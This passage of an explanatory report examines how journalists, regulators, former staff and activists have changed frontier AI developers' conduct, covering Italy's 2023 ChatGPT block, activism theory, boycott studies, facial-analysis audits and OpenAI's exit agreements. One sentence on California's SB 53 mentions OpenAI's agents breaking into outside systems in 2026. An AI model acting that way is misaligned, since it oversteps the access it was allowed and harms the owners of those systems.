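# Episodes in which outside parties changed frontier AI developers' conduct

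## What it means for outsiders to change a developer's conduct

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the best known; others include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies make most decisions themselves, including how long to test a model and what staff may say after they leave. Sometimes an outside party, meaning a person or group without authority inside the company, gets one of these decisions changed. The outside party may be a journalist, a former employee, a watchdog group, a family, a legislator, a regulator, a state attorney general or a coalition.

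A concession is a change in conduct, contract, product or structure that a developer makes after an outside party has asked for it. This definition deliberately doesn't require that the request caused the change. Judging how much the outsider contributed, and how much other causes did, is a separate and harder task called attribution.

Outsiders work mainly by five means. Publicity damages a company's reputation and sometimes drives away customers and recruits. Litigation can end in damages or a court order, and it can make internal documents public long before then. In an official investigation, a regulator or attorney general can demand answers, and some regulators can stop a product. Legislation binds every developer at once, though it is slow and developers lobby over the text. Finally, customers can cancel and employees can resign. Each of these gives outsiders some leverage, meaning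 the ability to harm a developer or withhold something it needs. Few outsiders have more than that. Theorists of regulation have proposed tripartism, under which public-interest groups would have access to information, a place in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and legal standing, but most people who press AI companies lack these rights.

### The promises and the law

Judging whether a developer changed its conduct or broke a promise requires a standard to compare its conduct against. Until 2025, that standard was mostly a set of public commitments that companies made voluntarily.

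On 21 July 2023 the White House announced safety promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies agreed to have their own staff and outside experts test new models for dangers before release, to share information about risks with governments and with one another, and to guard model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. They also promised to report publicly what each significant new model can do and where it falls short. Developers usually do this in a model card or system card, a document on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. The promises on testing and reporting covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies accepted no penalty for breaking any of the promises.

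The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, are more exact. (Some press copies misdate them, which matters when judging whether a company acted before or after it promised.) Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, naming the levels of severe risk it would regard as intolerable without adequate safeguards. If no safeguard could keep a model below those levels, the company would not develop or deploy it. Outsiders can check much of this, since they can see whether a framework is on the company's website by a given day. Critics allege that several signatories have since broken these commitments.

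California turned part of this into law with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer with over $500 million in yearly revenue that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Outside pressure from two directions shaped the law. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, credited the recommendations of a working group that Newsom had convened (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Technology companies then lobbied successfully to weaken the bill, according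 to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments reduced the range of employees protected as whistleblowers. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) pointed out that the law did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. In November 2026 California published recommendations for further legislation, including continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

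In the European Union, the duties come from the AI Act. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. A company may decline to sign the code, but it must then show another way that it complies with the Act. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, the developer of a model in the most capable class (the Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 computing operations) must write a safety framework, assess and reduce severe risks before release, send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office, and report serious incidents within deadlines of two to fifteen days. The Act's duties for such models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever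 is higher. Much of the paperwork goes only to the AI Office, so a journalist may learn less from it than from what SB 53 requires a company to publish on its website.

### Four questions and three grades of evidence

Suppose a newspaper exposes a practice on Monday and the company drops it on Friday. The newspaper will probably take the credit. But the company may have made its decision a month earlier, or a large customer may have complained in private, or a law may have been about to forbid the practice anyway. A claim that an outsider changed a developer's conduct therefore has to answer four questions:

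1. What did the developer do before?
2. What did the outsider do, and what exactly did the outsider ask for?
3. What changed, and when?
4. What else could explain the change?

People tend not to check what a company was already doing before an outsider made a demand, so the company can announce an old practice as new. The exact wording of the demand also matters. If a company does what an outsider asked in every detail, this is unlikely to be a coincidence, whereas almost anything the company does next will fit a vague call for "more safety".

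The strongest evidence that outside pressure changed a company's conduct is a signed agreement or an internal document. A settlement shows what the company gave and what it got in return, and an email that managers never expected to leak shows what worried them. The company's own public statement is weaker evidence because the company has reasons to slant it. It may deny that pressure worked, for fear of inviting more, or it may flatter a regulator whose goodwill it wants. Timing alone is the weakest evidence. Dates can rule out a cause, since a demand cannot have produced a change that came before it, but they can hardly ever establish one.

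### Italy's block on ChatGPT, spring 2023

Italy's block on ChatGPT is a good test of the method because the case is small and nearly every step in it is documented.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when it had no establishment in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, learned of this from the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative. It suspected that OpenAI had given no proper notice to the people whose data it collected, had no legal basis for training models on those data, let ChatGPT produce false information about people, and had no filter to keep out children under 13, although it did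 not intend the service for them. This account comes from Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the authority later fined OpenAI. The authority was OpenAI's accuser, and OpenAI contested its version in court, though anyone could have checked whether there was an age filter by opening an account.

On 30 March the Garante's president issued an emergency order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, temporarily banning OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI then shut Italian users out of ChatGPT and told the authority that it would cooperate, according to the legal database IRIS Merlin. It offered a meeting on 3 April, its top managers spoke to the Garante by video on 5 April, and in letters of 6 and 7 April it asked the authority to lift the order. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11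 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine terms, and the ban on processing would end on the day OpenAI had met the first seven. The table lists the terms beside OpenAI's replies, as the Garante Privacy decision summarises them.

| What the Garante demanded | Deadline (2023) | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A public notice on how and why OpenAI trains on personal data, and on people's rights | 30 April | Published a privacy policy that covers training |
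| 2. A tool for anyone, user or not, to object to such use | 30 April | Put up a form for European users to object or ask for erasure |
| 3. A tool to correct false personal data, or erase them where correction is impossible | 30 April | Said it was still researching correction; took requests by email or through the same form |
| 4. A link to the notice where people see it before they register | 30 April | Added links to the home, log-in and registration pages |
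| 5. No more reliance on contract as the legal basis for training on users' data | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest" as the basis |
| 6. An easy way for users to object to training on their data | 30 April | Offered an opt-out form |
| 7. An age gate based on the age a user declares | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and refused those under 13; asked those under 18 to confirm a parent's consent |
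| 8. A plan for real age verification | 31 May, in operation from 30 September | Listed options in May; chose an outside firm, Yoti, in September |
| 9. An information campaign in all the main Italian media, with content agreed in advance | 15 May | Ran a newspaper interview and advertisements without prior agreement |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had dealt with the first seven points, and Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* dates the Garante's announcement about the service to the same day. The block had lasted four weeks. The trade site PPC Land dates ChatGPT's return to 11 April in *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, but the Garante set its conditions that day, and OpenAI had not yet met them.

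OpenAI mostly changed notices, forms and sign-up pages. It continued to train on personal data but changed the legal basis it gave for doing so. It offered little beyond more research in response to the demand that it correct falsehoods, the only demand that concerned how a language model works. The age gate relies on users to state their own age, so it will mostly keep out children who answer truthfully. OpenAI did more than required in one respect, because the Garante had asked for tools at least for people connecting from Italy and OpenAI opened its objection form to people across the EU, as IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* also noted.

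The Garante very probably determined the date and form of these changes, though OpenAI might have made some of them later without it. OpenAI had already begun some privacy work. The first draft of its data protection impact assessment, in which a company sets out the privacy risks of what it does, dates from 24 February 2023, almost five weeks before the block. It founded its Irish subsidiary on 24 March, six days before the block, so the Garante's order cannot have been the reason for that step. Other European authorities also opened proceedings over the same conduct, which may be why the objection form reached beyond Italy. But none of this explains why the changes followed the Garante's list point by point, or why they came seventeen days after the Garante wrote it and two days before the deadline, while Italians could not use the product. The Garante's written conditions and OpenAI's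 written reply to each are about as good as a signed agreement as evidence of the Garante's influence. It is less certain that OpenAI's practice matched its letter, because the letter is the main evidence for that.

The Garante had much less success with the two demands it had not tied to the block. OpenAI launched the media campaign without consulting the Garante, which objected strongly and in June 2023 called the company's further plans below expectations. For age verification, OpenAI announced in September that Yoti would check identity documents or estimate a user's age from a selfie, but the Garante was not satisfied. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for failing to report the data breach, training without an established legal basis, poor transparency, the missing age checks and the campaign, and ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI appealed and complained that the fine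 far exceeded its Italian revenue at the time, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026).

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision, including both penalties. It had already suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI lodge a guarantee for the full amount. The judge decided the case on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante was not competent to act, and made no finding on whether OpenAI broke the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority of the country where a company has its sole EU establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Italian penalty proceedings began. The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that OpenAI had completed before that date. The judge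 disagreed, partly because a court would then have to examine the merits of a case to determine who was competent to hear it, and held that the Garante should have sent the file to Ireland's authority, as other authorities had.

The annulment does not affect the concessions of April 2023, because OpenAI had challenged only the decision of November 2024. The Tribunale di Roma itself noted that a national authority may take provisional measures in urgent cases even where another authority leads. The Garante got seven answers in a month with an order that closed the Italian market to OpenAI overnight, but got nothing from a fine that took it nineteen months to impose. After the annulment, OpenAI said it had always been committed to its users' privacy, a comment that did not acknowledge that the Garante had changed anything.

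The fine had been the only final GDPR enforcement decision of its kind in Europe, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the legal scholar Theodore Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga explain why they do not find the court's reasoning on competence persuasive. They worry, as PPC Land sets out at length, that the Garante has lost jurisdiction over the case without Ireland's authority clearly gaining it, since OpenAI had no Irish establishment when ChatGPT came out. Possibly no authority in Europe can now judge the launch, and other foreign companies could also launch first and set up in Ireland later. In June 2026 the Garante could still appeal to the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's supreme court.

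## What theory and studies of other industries predict

Activists pressed timber companies, banks and clothing brands long before anyone pressed an AI developer, and lawyers, economists and sociologists have studied how those companies responded. Their work is useful here because they made most of their predictions before the AI cases arose, and so could not have fitted those predictions to the outcomes. It can't show what happened inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

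### Tripartism and the problem of capture

The lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out tripartism in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) and in a long article, *Tripartism* (2018), first printed in 1991. They started from the dilemma that long acquaintance between a regulator and a firm may lead to cooperation but also breeds capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, and sometimes outright corruption. When the two deal with each other year after year, each can reward the other's good behaviour and punish bad behaviour the next time they meet. Over time they may learn to cooperate, with the firm fixing problems without a fight and the inspector going easy on small lapses. The usual remedies for capture and corruption are to leave officials little discretion, give one agency several industries to look after,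 and rotate staff, but all of these also damage the relationship on which cooperation depends.

Ayres and Braithwaite would keep the relationship between the regulator and the firm but add a public-interest group, such as an environmental organisation. The group would have a seat in the negotiations, see everything the regulator sees, and be able to take the firm to court when the regulator did not. A firm would then gain much less from winning over the regulator. The group would need the regulator's information to sue well, and it would be easy to ignore if it couldn't sue.

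One objection is that the firm can capture the group as well, or that the group may speak for its donors and staff rather than for the public. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that rival groups should be able to compete for the position. Rivals could then use a group's capture as grounds for replacing it, and the firm would have to capture every successor too. This reply deals better with capture than with poor representation, because competition favours people who are already organised, and some members of the public have no group at all. A zealous group could also block a bargain from which everyone would gain. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that some forms of capture are desirable. An example might be an inspector who overlooks late paperwork at a plant that is safer than the law requires.

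*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare better. Another critic, the legal scholar Lawrence Baxter, doubts in his writing on banks that anyone can reliably tell who has captured whom, and adds that there are many "public participations." In AI, too, a bereaved family, a newspaper and a group worried about human extinction may all claim to speak for the public while asking for different things.

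People who pressure AI companies lack the rights that tripartism would give them, so they often depend on leaks for information, make their demands through the press, and have to persuade an attorney general to act for them.

### When a company gives in

Economists use the term private politics for attempts to change a company's practices without going through a legislature, agency or court. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, modelled such a campaign as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The activist names a demand, a reward for meeting it and a harm for refusing. The company concedes if its profit after the change, plus the reward, is at least as large as its profit under the old practice minus the harm.

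Activists can seldom offer a reward worth much, because few customers will pay more for a product that activists have praised, so the simplest form of the model leaves the reward out. The harm is also uncertain. In a footnote, Baron and Diermeier multiply it by the probability that the activist can raise the money to inflict it, and the same step works for any other reason a threat might fail. A company then concedes when

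C < q × H

where C is the cost of conceding, H is the loss the company will suffer if the campaign does its harm, and q is the probability that it does.

In an example with invented numbers, Company A sells a chatbot to the public and would lose $50 million if a campaign against it succeeded. Company B sells to a few industrial customers that a boycott wouldn't reach, and would lose $5 million. The campaign has a 20 per cent chance of success against either company, so the expected loss is $10 million for A and $1 million for B.

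| Demand (invented) | Cost of conceding | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report on the day of release | $0.5 million | Concedes | Concedes |
| Pay for an outside audit every year | $6 million | Concedes | Refuses |
| Postpone a model by three months | $80 million | Refuses | Refuses |

An activist group that can afford only one campaign will target A, even if B behaves worse, because A will concede more. It will demand the audit, even though it may care most about the delay, because A would refuse the delay. Delaying would cost A $80 million, while even a campaign that was certain to succeed would cost it only $50 million. Securing the delay would take an opponent able to do more damage, such as a regulator with an even chance of closing a market worth $200 million to A, which is an expected loss of $100 million.

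Italy's Garante had that kind of power over ChatGPT in April 2023. OpenAI was careless about the media campaign the Garante had ordered, which also fits the model. The campaign was cheap, but OpenAI could get the block lifted without running it.

In the full model, activists have even more reason to choose demands that cost the company little. In Baron and Diermeier's algebraic example, halving the company's cost per unit of change quadruples the change that the activist should demand. The same pressure now secures twice as much change, and because the activist gets more for the effort, it is worth applying twice as much pressure. The activist's best threat also grows with the chance that the company will yield, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. If that chance rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the best threat becomes four times as large.

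Companies therefore have a reason to look stubborn. Baron and Diermeier show that a company inclined to give in can gain by acting like one that isn't, for instance by fighting lawsuits it might otherwise settle.

Many of the examples come from the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an American environmental group that expected a campaign to last three to five years and cost about $1 million a year. For its climate campaign, RAN targeted Ford rather than General Motors, although General Motors had done more to oppose action on climate change. Ford had one prominent brand, a chairman with a record of supporting environmental causes, and the worst fleet fuel economy of the American carmakers, and other groups were already campaigning against it. Few consumers knew the timber company Boise Cascade, so RAN targeted the businesses that bought from it. It won over the copy-shop chain Kinko's and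 then the home-improvement chain Home Depot. Lowe's, a rival of Home Depot, agreed before RAN had run any advertisements against it. Boise Cascade, which stood to lose part of its market, then stopped logging in old-growth forests.

The Lowe's case shows how hard it can be to tell from public events what changed a company's conduct. RAN had carried out its threats before, and Lowe's could expect it to do so again, so the pressure worked while leaving little public evidence. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* describes a related case, in which pressure from RAN made Greenpeace a more appealing partner for the office-supplies chain Staples. An observer who saw only the partnership would wrongly credit Greenpeace.

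A company can sometimes forestall a campaign by changing its practices first. In Baron and Diermeier's example, it needs to make less than half the change the activist would otherwise have demanded. But if the company can't trust the activist not to come back for more, it does better to wait. Companies that have already conceded want their competitors to bear the same cost. After Citigroup gave in to the Rainforest Action Network over financing environmentally damaging projects, its chief executive offered to call the group's next targets, Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and urge them to do the same.

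These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since Baron and Diermeier chose them and drew partly on RAN's own account. The model also assumes that activists can see whether a company has done what it promised, but research on symbolic compliance gives reasons to doubt that they can.

### Boycotts and environmental campaigns

The sociologist Brayden King tested part of this logic statistically in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), using boycotts of American companies that major newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got a lot of media attention, and this effect was strongest where a company's reputation or sales had already been falling. In the terms of the model, coverage raises q, and a company that has just been through a scandal has a larger H.

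Boycotts fail more often than not. King's later paper, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), estimated that "at least a quarter" of prominent boycotts win some concession, citing his own work and that of the psychologist Monroe Friedman. The share for all boycotts is probably lower, because the sample excludes boycotts that no newspaper covered, and most of those presumably won nothing. The link between coverage and success also doesn't prove that coverage causes success, because reporters may be drawn to boycotts that are already hurting their targets. King (2011) found that market damage and press attention increase each other.

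Share prices give some idea of the size of the harm. King analysed 133 boycotts against 177 firms, according to the Kellogg School of Management, where he works. A target's share price fell by half a per cent on average after the announcement, and by 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage if the boycott lasted. Such falls could matter to managers even if customers kept buying as before. King has since wondered whether campaigns have become so common that each one has less effect, and has suggested that some companies might do better to "wait it out", according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research.

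Environmental campaigns use a wider range of tactics than boycotts alone. In *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, Eesley and Lenox (2006) compiled data on more than 600 actions by secondary stakeholders, which are groups with a concern about a company but no contract with it. They judged how seriously a company took a group by the company's actions rather than by its managers' opinions of the group. They also treated power, legitimacy and urgency as specific to each combination of group, request and firm, so the same group may influence one company but not another.

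According to Boston College's *What drives firm response to stakeholders?*, such research generally finds that companies respond better to groups with more money and to requests the public regards as legitimate. They are also more likely to agree when a group has approached several companies at once. This seems to conflict with King's observation that the most successful boycotts usually concentrate on a single well-known company. Both could be right. Concentrating on one company makes a better story and so raises the harm it can expect, while approaching several makes it easier to concede, because a company that gives way no longer has to fear that its competitors will carry on as before.

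All these figures are harder to interpret because activists don't pick their targets at random. If they choose companies that are likely to yield, a high success rate reflects that choice as much as their power. Lenox and Eesley (2009), in *Private Environmental Activism and the Selection and Response of Firm Targets*, therefore studied the choice of target together with the response. Eesley, Decelles and Lenox (2021), in *Through the Mud or in the Boardroom*, compared tactics and found that protests and boycotts were associated with media attention, whereas lawsuits and shareholder votes were associated with investors' perception of risk. A lawsuit may therefore worry a company's investors even if it gets little coverage.

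### Who finds out

A campaign can't start until somebody outside the company's leadership knows there is a problem. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied who first exposed alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and kept 216 after removing small and foreign companies, dismissed suits, settlements under $3 million and several other kinds of doubtful case. The frauds are alleged because nearly all the companies settled without admitting anything. Dyck and colleagues read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who had brought it to light.

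In 152 of the cases Dyck and colleagues studied, somebody other than the company's own management or board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17 per cent of these, and the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each. Auditors exposed about 10 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which is responsible for policing such fraud, 7 per cent. When Dyck and colleagues weighted the cases by the size of the fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24 per cent, probably because a journalist gains more from exposing a large fraud than a small one.

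"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" offers a useful model for attribution. It credits whoever set events in motion, who was often not the person the public remembers. For Enron, it credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive widely known as the whistleblower. The paper notes that some journalists may have had a secret tip from an employee, in which case its figure for frauds revealed by employees is too low.

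Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82 per cent said that they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties significantly changed as a result. Financial rewards encouraged employees to come forward. A federal law on fraud against the government gives the person who reports it between 15 and 30 per cent of what the government recovers. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where such rewards are most often available, and 14 per cent in other industries. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was, and they found no sign that the rewards encouraged frivolous suits.

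The study covers only frauds that came out, so it can't show how many stayed hidden. It also follows cases only until discovery, and exposing a practice doesn't always change it. An AI developer's employee who reports that a safety test was cut short may get no reward to offset the loss of a career, because cutting a test short is usually not a fraud against the government.

### The facial-analysis audits

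The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from an earlier generation of AI products. *Gender Shades*, a study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. On portraits of members of parliament, chosen to balance sex and skin tone, the products of IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (sold as Face++) made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the paper in December 2017 with the vendors' names removed, and the results became public, with names, in February 2018.

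*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two vendors that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the percentage of all processed faces that each product misclassified. For each of the first three vendors, the second figure is the earlier error rate minus the reported improvement.

| Vendor | Named in the first audit | Error, May 2017 | Error, August 2018 |
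|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | No | No test | 6.6 |
| Amazon | No | No test | 8.7 |

All three named vendors had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Their error rates for darker-skinned women, the group on which they had done badly in the audit, fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, while those for lighter-skinned men barely changed. Microsoft's gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5, but IBM still had a gap of 16.7 points. Amazon misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5 per cent.

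Coincidence is unlikely, because the companies improved where the audit had found fault and had no copy of the test images to practise on. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their cells in the table are empty. This is a serious weakness, because the two may have improved just as much from a worse start, and their changes can't be compared with those of the first three companies. Vendors also weren't assigned to the two groups at random. Buolamwini and Gebru had picked the first three partly for their importance in the market. The second audit added Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had spoken publicly about the first audit. Kairos, at least, therefore knew about the problem, which makes the two groups less distinct. Better training data were also spreading through the industry. The design can't separate the effect of being named from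 the effects of the private warning beforehand, the press coverage, or seeing two competitors on the same list.

One IBM scientist said that the company's exchanges with Buolamwini had informed a new database of a million faces, which is some direct evidence of influence. Amazon disputed the second audit, arguing that guessing a person's sex is a different task from the face matching that police use. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM announced that it would leave the general facial-recognition business. Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year and later extended the suspension, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police without a federal law. The audits had given critics their best-known figures, but the protests are a more obvious reason for the timing. The named vendors had reduced their products' errors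 within months, but it took two years and a national crisis for companies to stop selling to the police.

### Predictions to test against the AI cases

1. Developers will give way on notices, contract terms and publication more often than on release dates, training methods or the sale of a profitable product.
2. A developer with a consumer brand, a recent scandal or an approval it urgently needs will concede more than one without, even if its conduct is no worse.
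3. Employees and journalists will bring more of the problems to light than official supervisors do, and employees who give their names will suffer for it.
4. Demands that get sustained news coverage will succeed more often than demands that don't, unless the outsider has legal power over something the developer needs.
5. A developer will accept a costly demand more readily when its competitors face the same one, and named companies will move further than companies that critics leave out.
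6. Once attention fades, developers will let a concession lapse if keeping it is expensive and outsiders can't see whether they have kept it.

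## Leaked contracts and OpenAI's exit agreements

The research on other industries predicts that developers will give up contract terms more readily than release dates or profitable products. For years OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and warned them that they could lose their equity if they refused. It gave up this contract term in May 2024, six days after a journalist described it publicly. The written evidence is unusually good because former employees leaked the contracts, along with emails and pages signed by executives.

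### How the agreements worked

OpenAI pays its staff partly in units, a form of equity that often makes up most of what an employee expects to earn. Units vest, or become the employee's property, on a schedule set in the contract. People in Silicon Valley generally regard vested equity as pay they have already received. But OpenAI is a private company, so its staff can't sell their units on a stock exchange. They have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy from them. OpenAI had held three tender offers by June 2024, according to CNBC (2024), and former employees could typically sell months after current ones.

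Vox obtained the incorporation papers of the company that holds this equity and reported that anyone who left OpenAI would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. Under the papers, OpenAI could also reduce to zero the units of anyone it dismissed, and it had absolute discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past grievances. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, reproduces the main clauses of OpenAI's broader version. Departing employees also promised, with no end date, not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, and to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". Anyone who broke these promises would have to compensate OpenAI for all the damage it might suffer. Employees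 got nothing new for signing, only permission to keep units they had already earned.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. One departing employee asked for another week, and an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement had to be signed within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and said the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

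Most departing employees signed the exit agreements. One refused and consulted a lawyer, and OpenAI then sent him new papers. It no longer threatened to cancel his units, but told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed, which would have left him no way to sell the units.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements since 2017. The estimate is rough because it comes from an incomplete list of former staff. The threat to equity came in 2019.

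### The week of 17 May 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). He refused to sign the exit agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. He believed he would lose his units as a result, and he thought they made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Because he had never promised secrecy, he could say publicly what he had given up.

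Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), published on Friday 17 May, revealed the lifelong ban on criticism, the ban on mentioning it and the threat to vested equity. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on the control of future AI systems, had resigned a few days earlier, and readers were already wondering why former staff said so little. After publication, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources thought this changed the policy. When she asked the company's spokesperson whether it did, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

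The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity. He wrote that OpenAI had never used it, that the company was already changing the papers, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He promised that nobody would lose vested units for refusing to sign. He did not release all the former employees who had already signed, but said that any who were worried about their agreements could contact him and the company would fix that too.

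Piper's second report appeared on Wednesday 22 May and drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling departing employees about the 60-day rule, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023. OpenAI told Vox that it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

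On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, CNBC reported. It also said it would not enforce the clauses against criticising the company or soliciting its staff and customers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

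### Did the reports cause the change?

Kwon gave staff another explanation in a message that also leaked. He said the team had caught the provision about a month earlier, and he took the blame for how long it had lasted. If he was right, OpenAI was already correcting a mistake when Vox wrote about it.

He says the discovery came in the second half of April, around the time Kokotajlo left without signing. The timing makes his account more believable, because such a refusal could easily have led someone to go back and read the clause. If that happened, a departing employee prompted the review.

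Other evidence counts against Kwon's account. He had signed a letter setting out the requirement, so it can hardly have been new to him, though he may have meant that the team only then recognised it as a mistake. The new papers for the departing employee who consulted a lawyer are also awkward for OpenAI. Vox did not date them, but if OpenAI sent them before April, somebody there had known for more than a month that the original threat was open to challenge. If it sent them later, it was replacing one threat with another while it was supposedly fixing the problem.

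OpenAI might well have rewritten the form for future leavers without any press coverage, but Vox very probably caused the general release of people who had already signed. The day after Piper's first report, Altman offered to help those who contacted him. OpenAI announced a general release, and said that it would approach former staff itself, only when Vox had the signed pages and was asking about them. Anger among OpenAI's own staff also pushed the company, but Piper's first report had set off that anger. Other troubles that week, including the resignations and the actress Scarlett Johansson's complaint that a ChatGPT voice resembled hers, may have made managers keener to end the affair quickly, but they don't explain why OpenAI released former staff from this particular clause.

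The evidence on whether Altman had known about the threat to equity is weaker. His signature proves that he approved the papers, but not that he read every clause, though Gizmodo took it to suggest that he had known. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, stated in a sworn declaration that Altman "had directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement", according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). Markov submitted the declaration with a brief by former employees in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Futurism reported that Altman had denied any knowledge of the clause at an all-staff meeting shortly before Vox published the papers he had signed.

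Markov's declaration is useful evidence of what Altman told employees, but Markov seems to have inferred what Altman knew from the same documents that everyone else could read. He worked for Anthropic, a competitor, by the time he made the statement, but he also held much of his savings in OpenAI equity and told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation. The judge declined to accept the brief, partly because it contained factual assertions that did not help her with the legal issues. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that a jury found for OpenAI in May 2026. Musk's case was about the company's nonprofit mission, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman knew about the exit agreements.

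The contracts also can't show how many people kept quiet because of them. Beth Barnes, who signed one and later became head of research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote in reply to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She had assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. Signing probably still affected her, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word. Jacob Hilton, another former employee who had signed, thought some people might have felt quite constrained and others might never have noticed the clause.

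### Why OpenAI gave way so quickly

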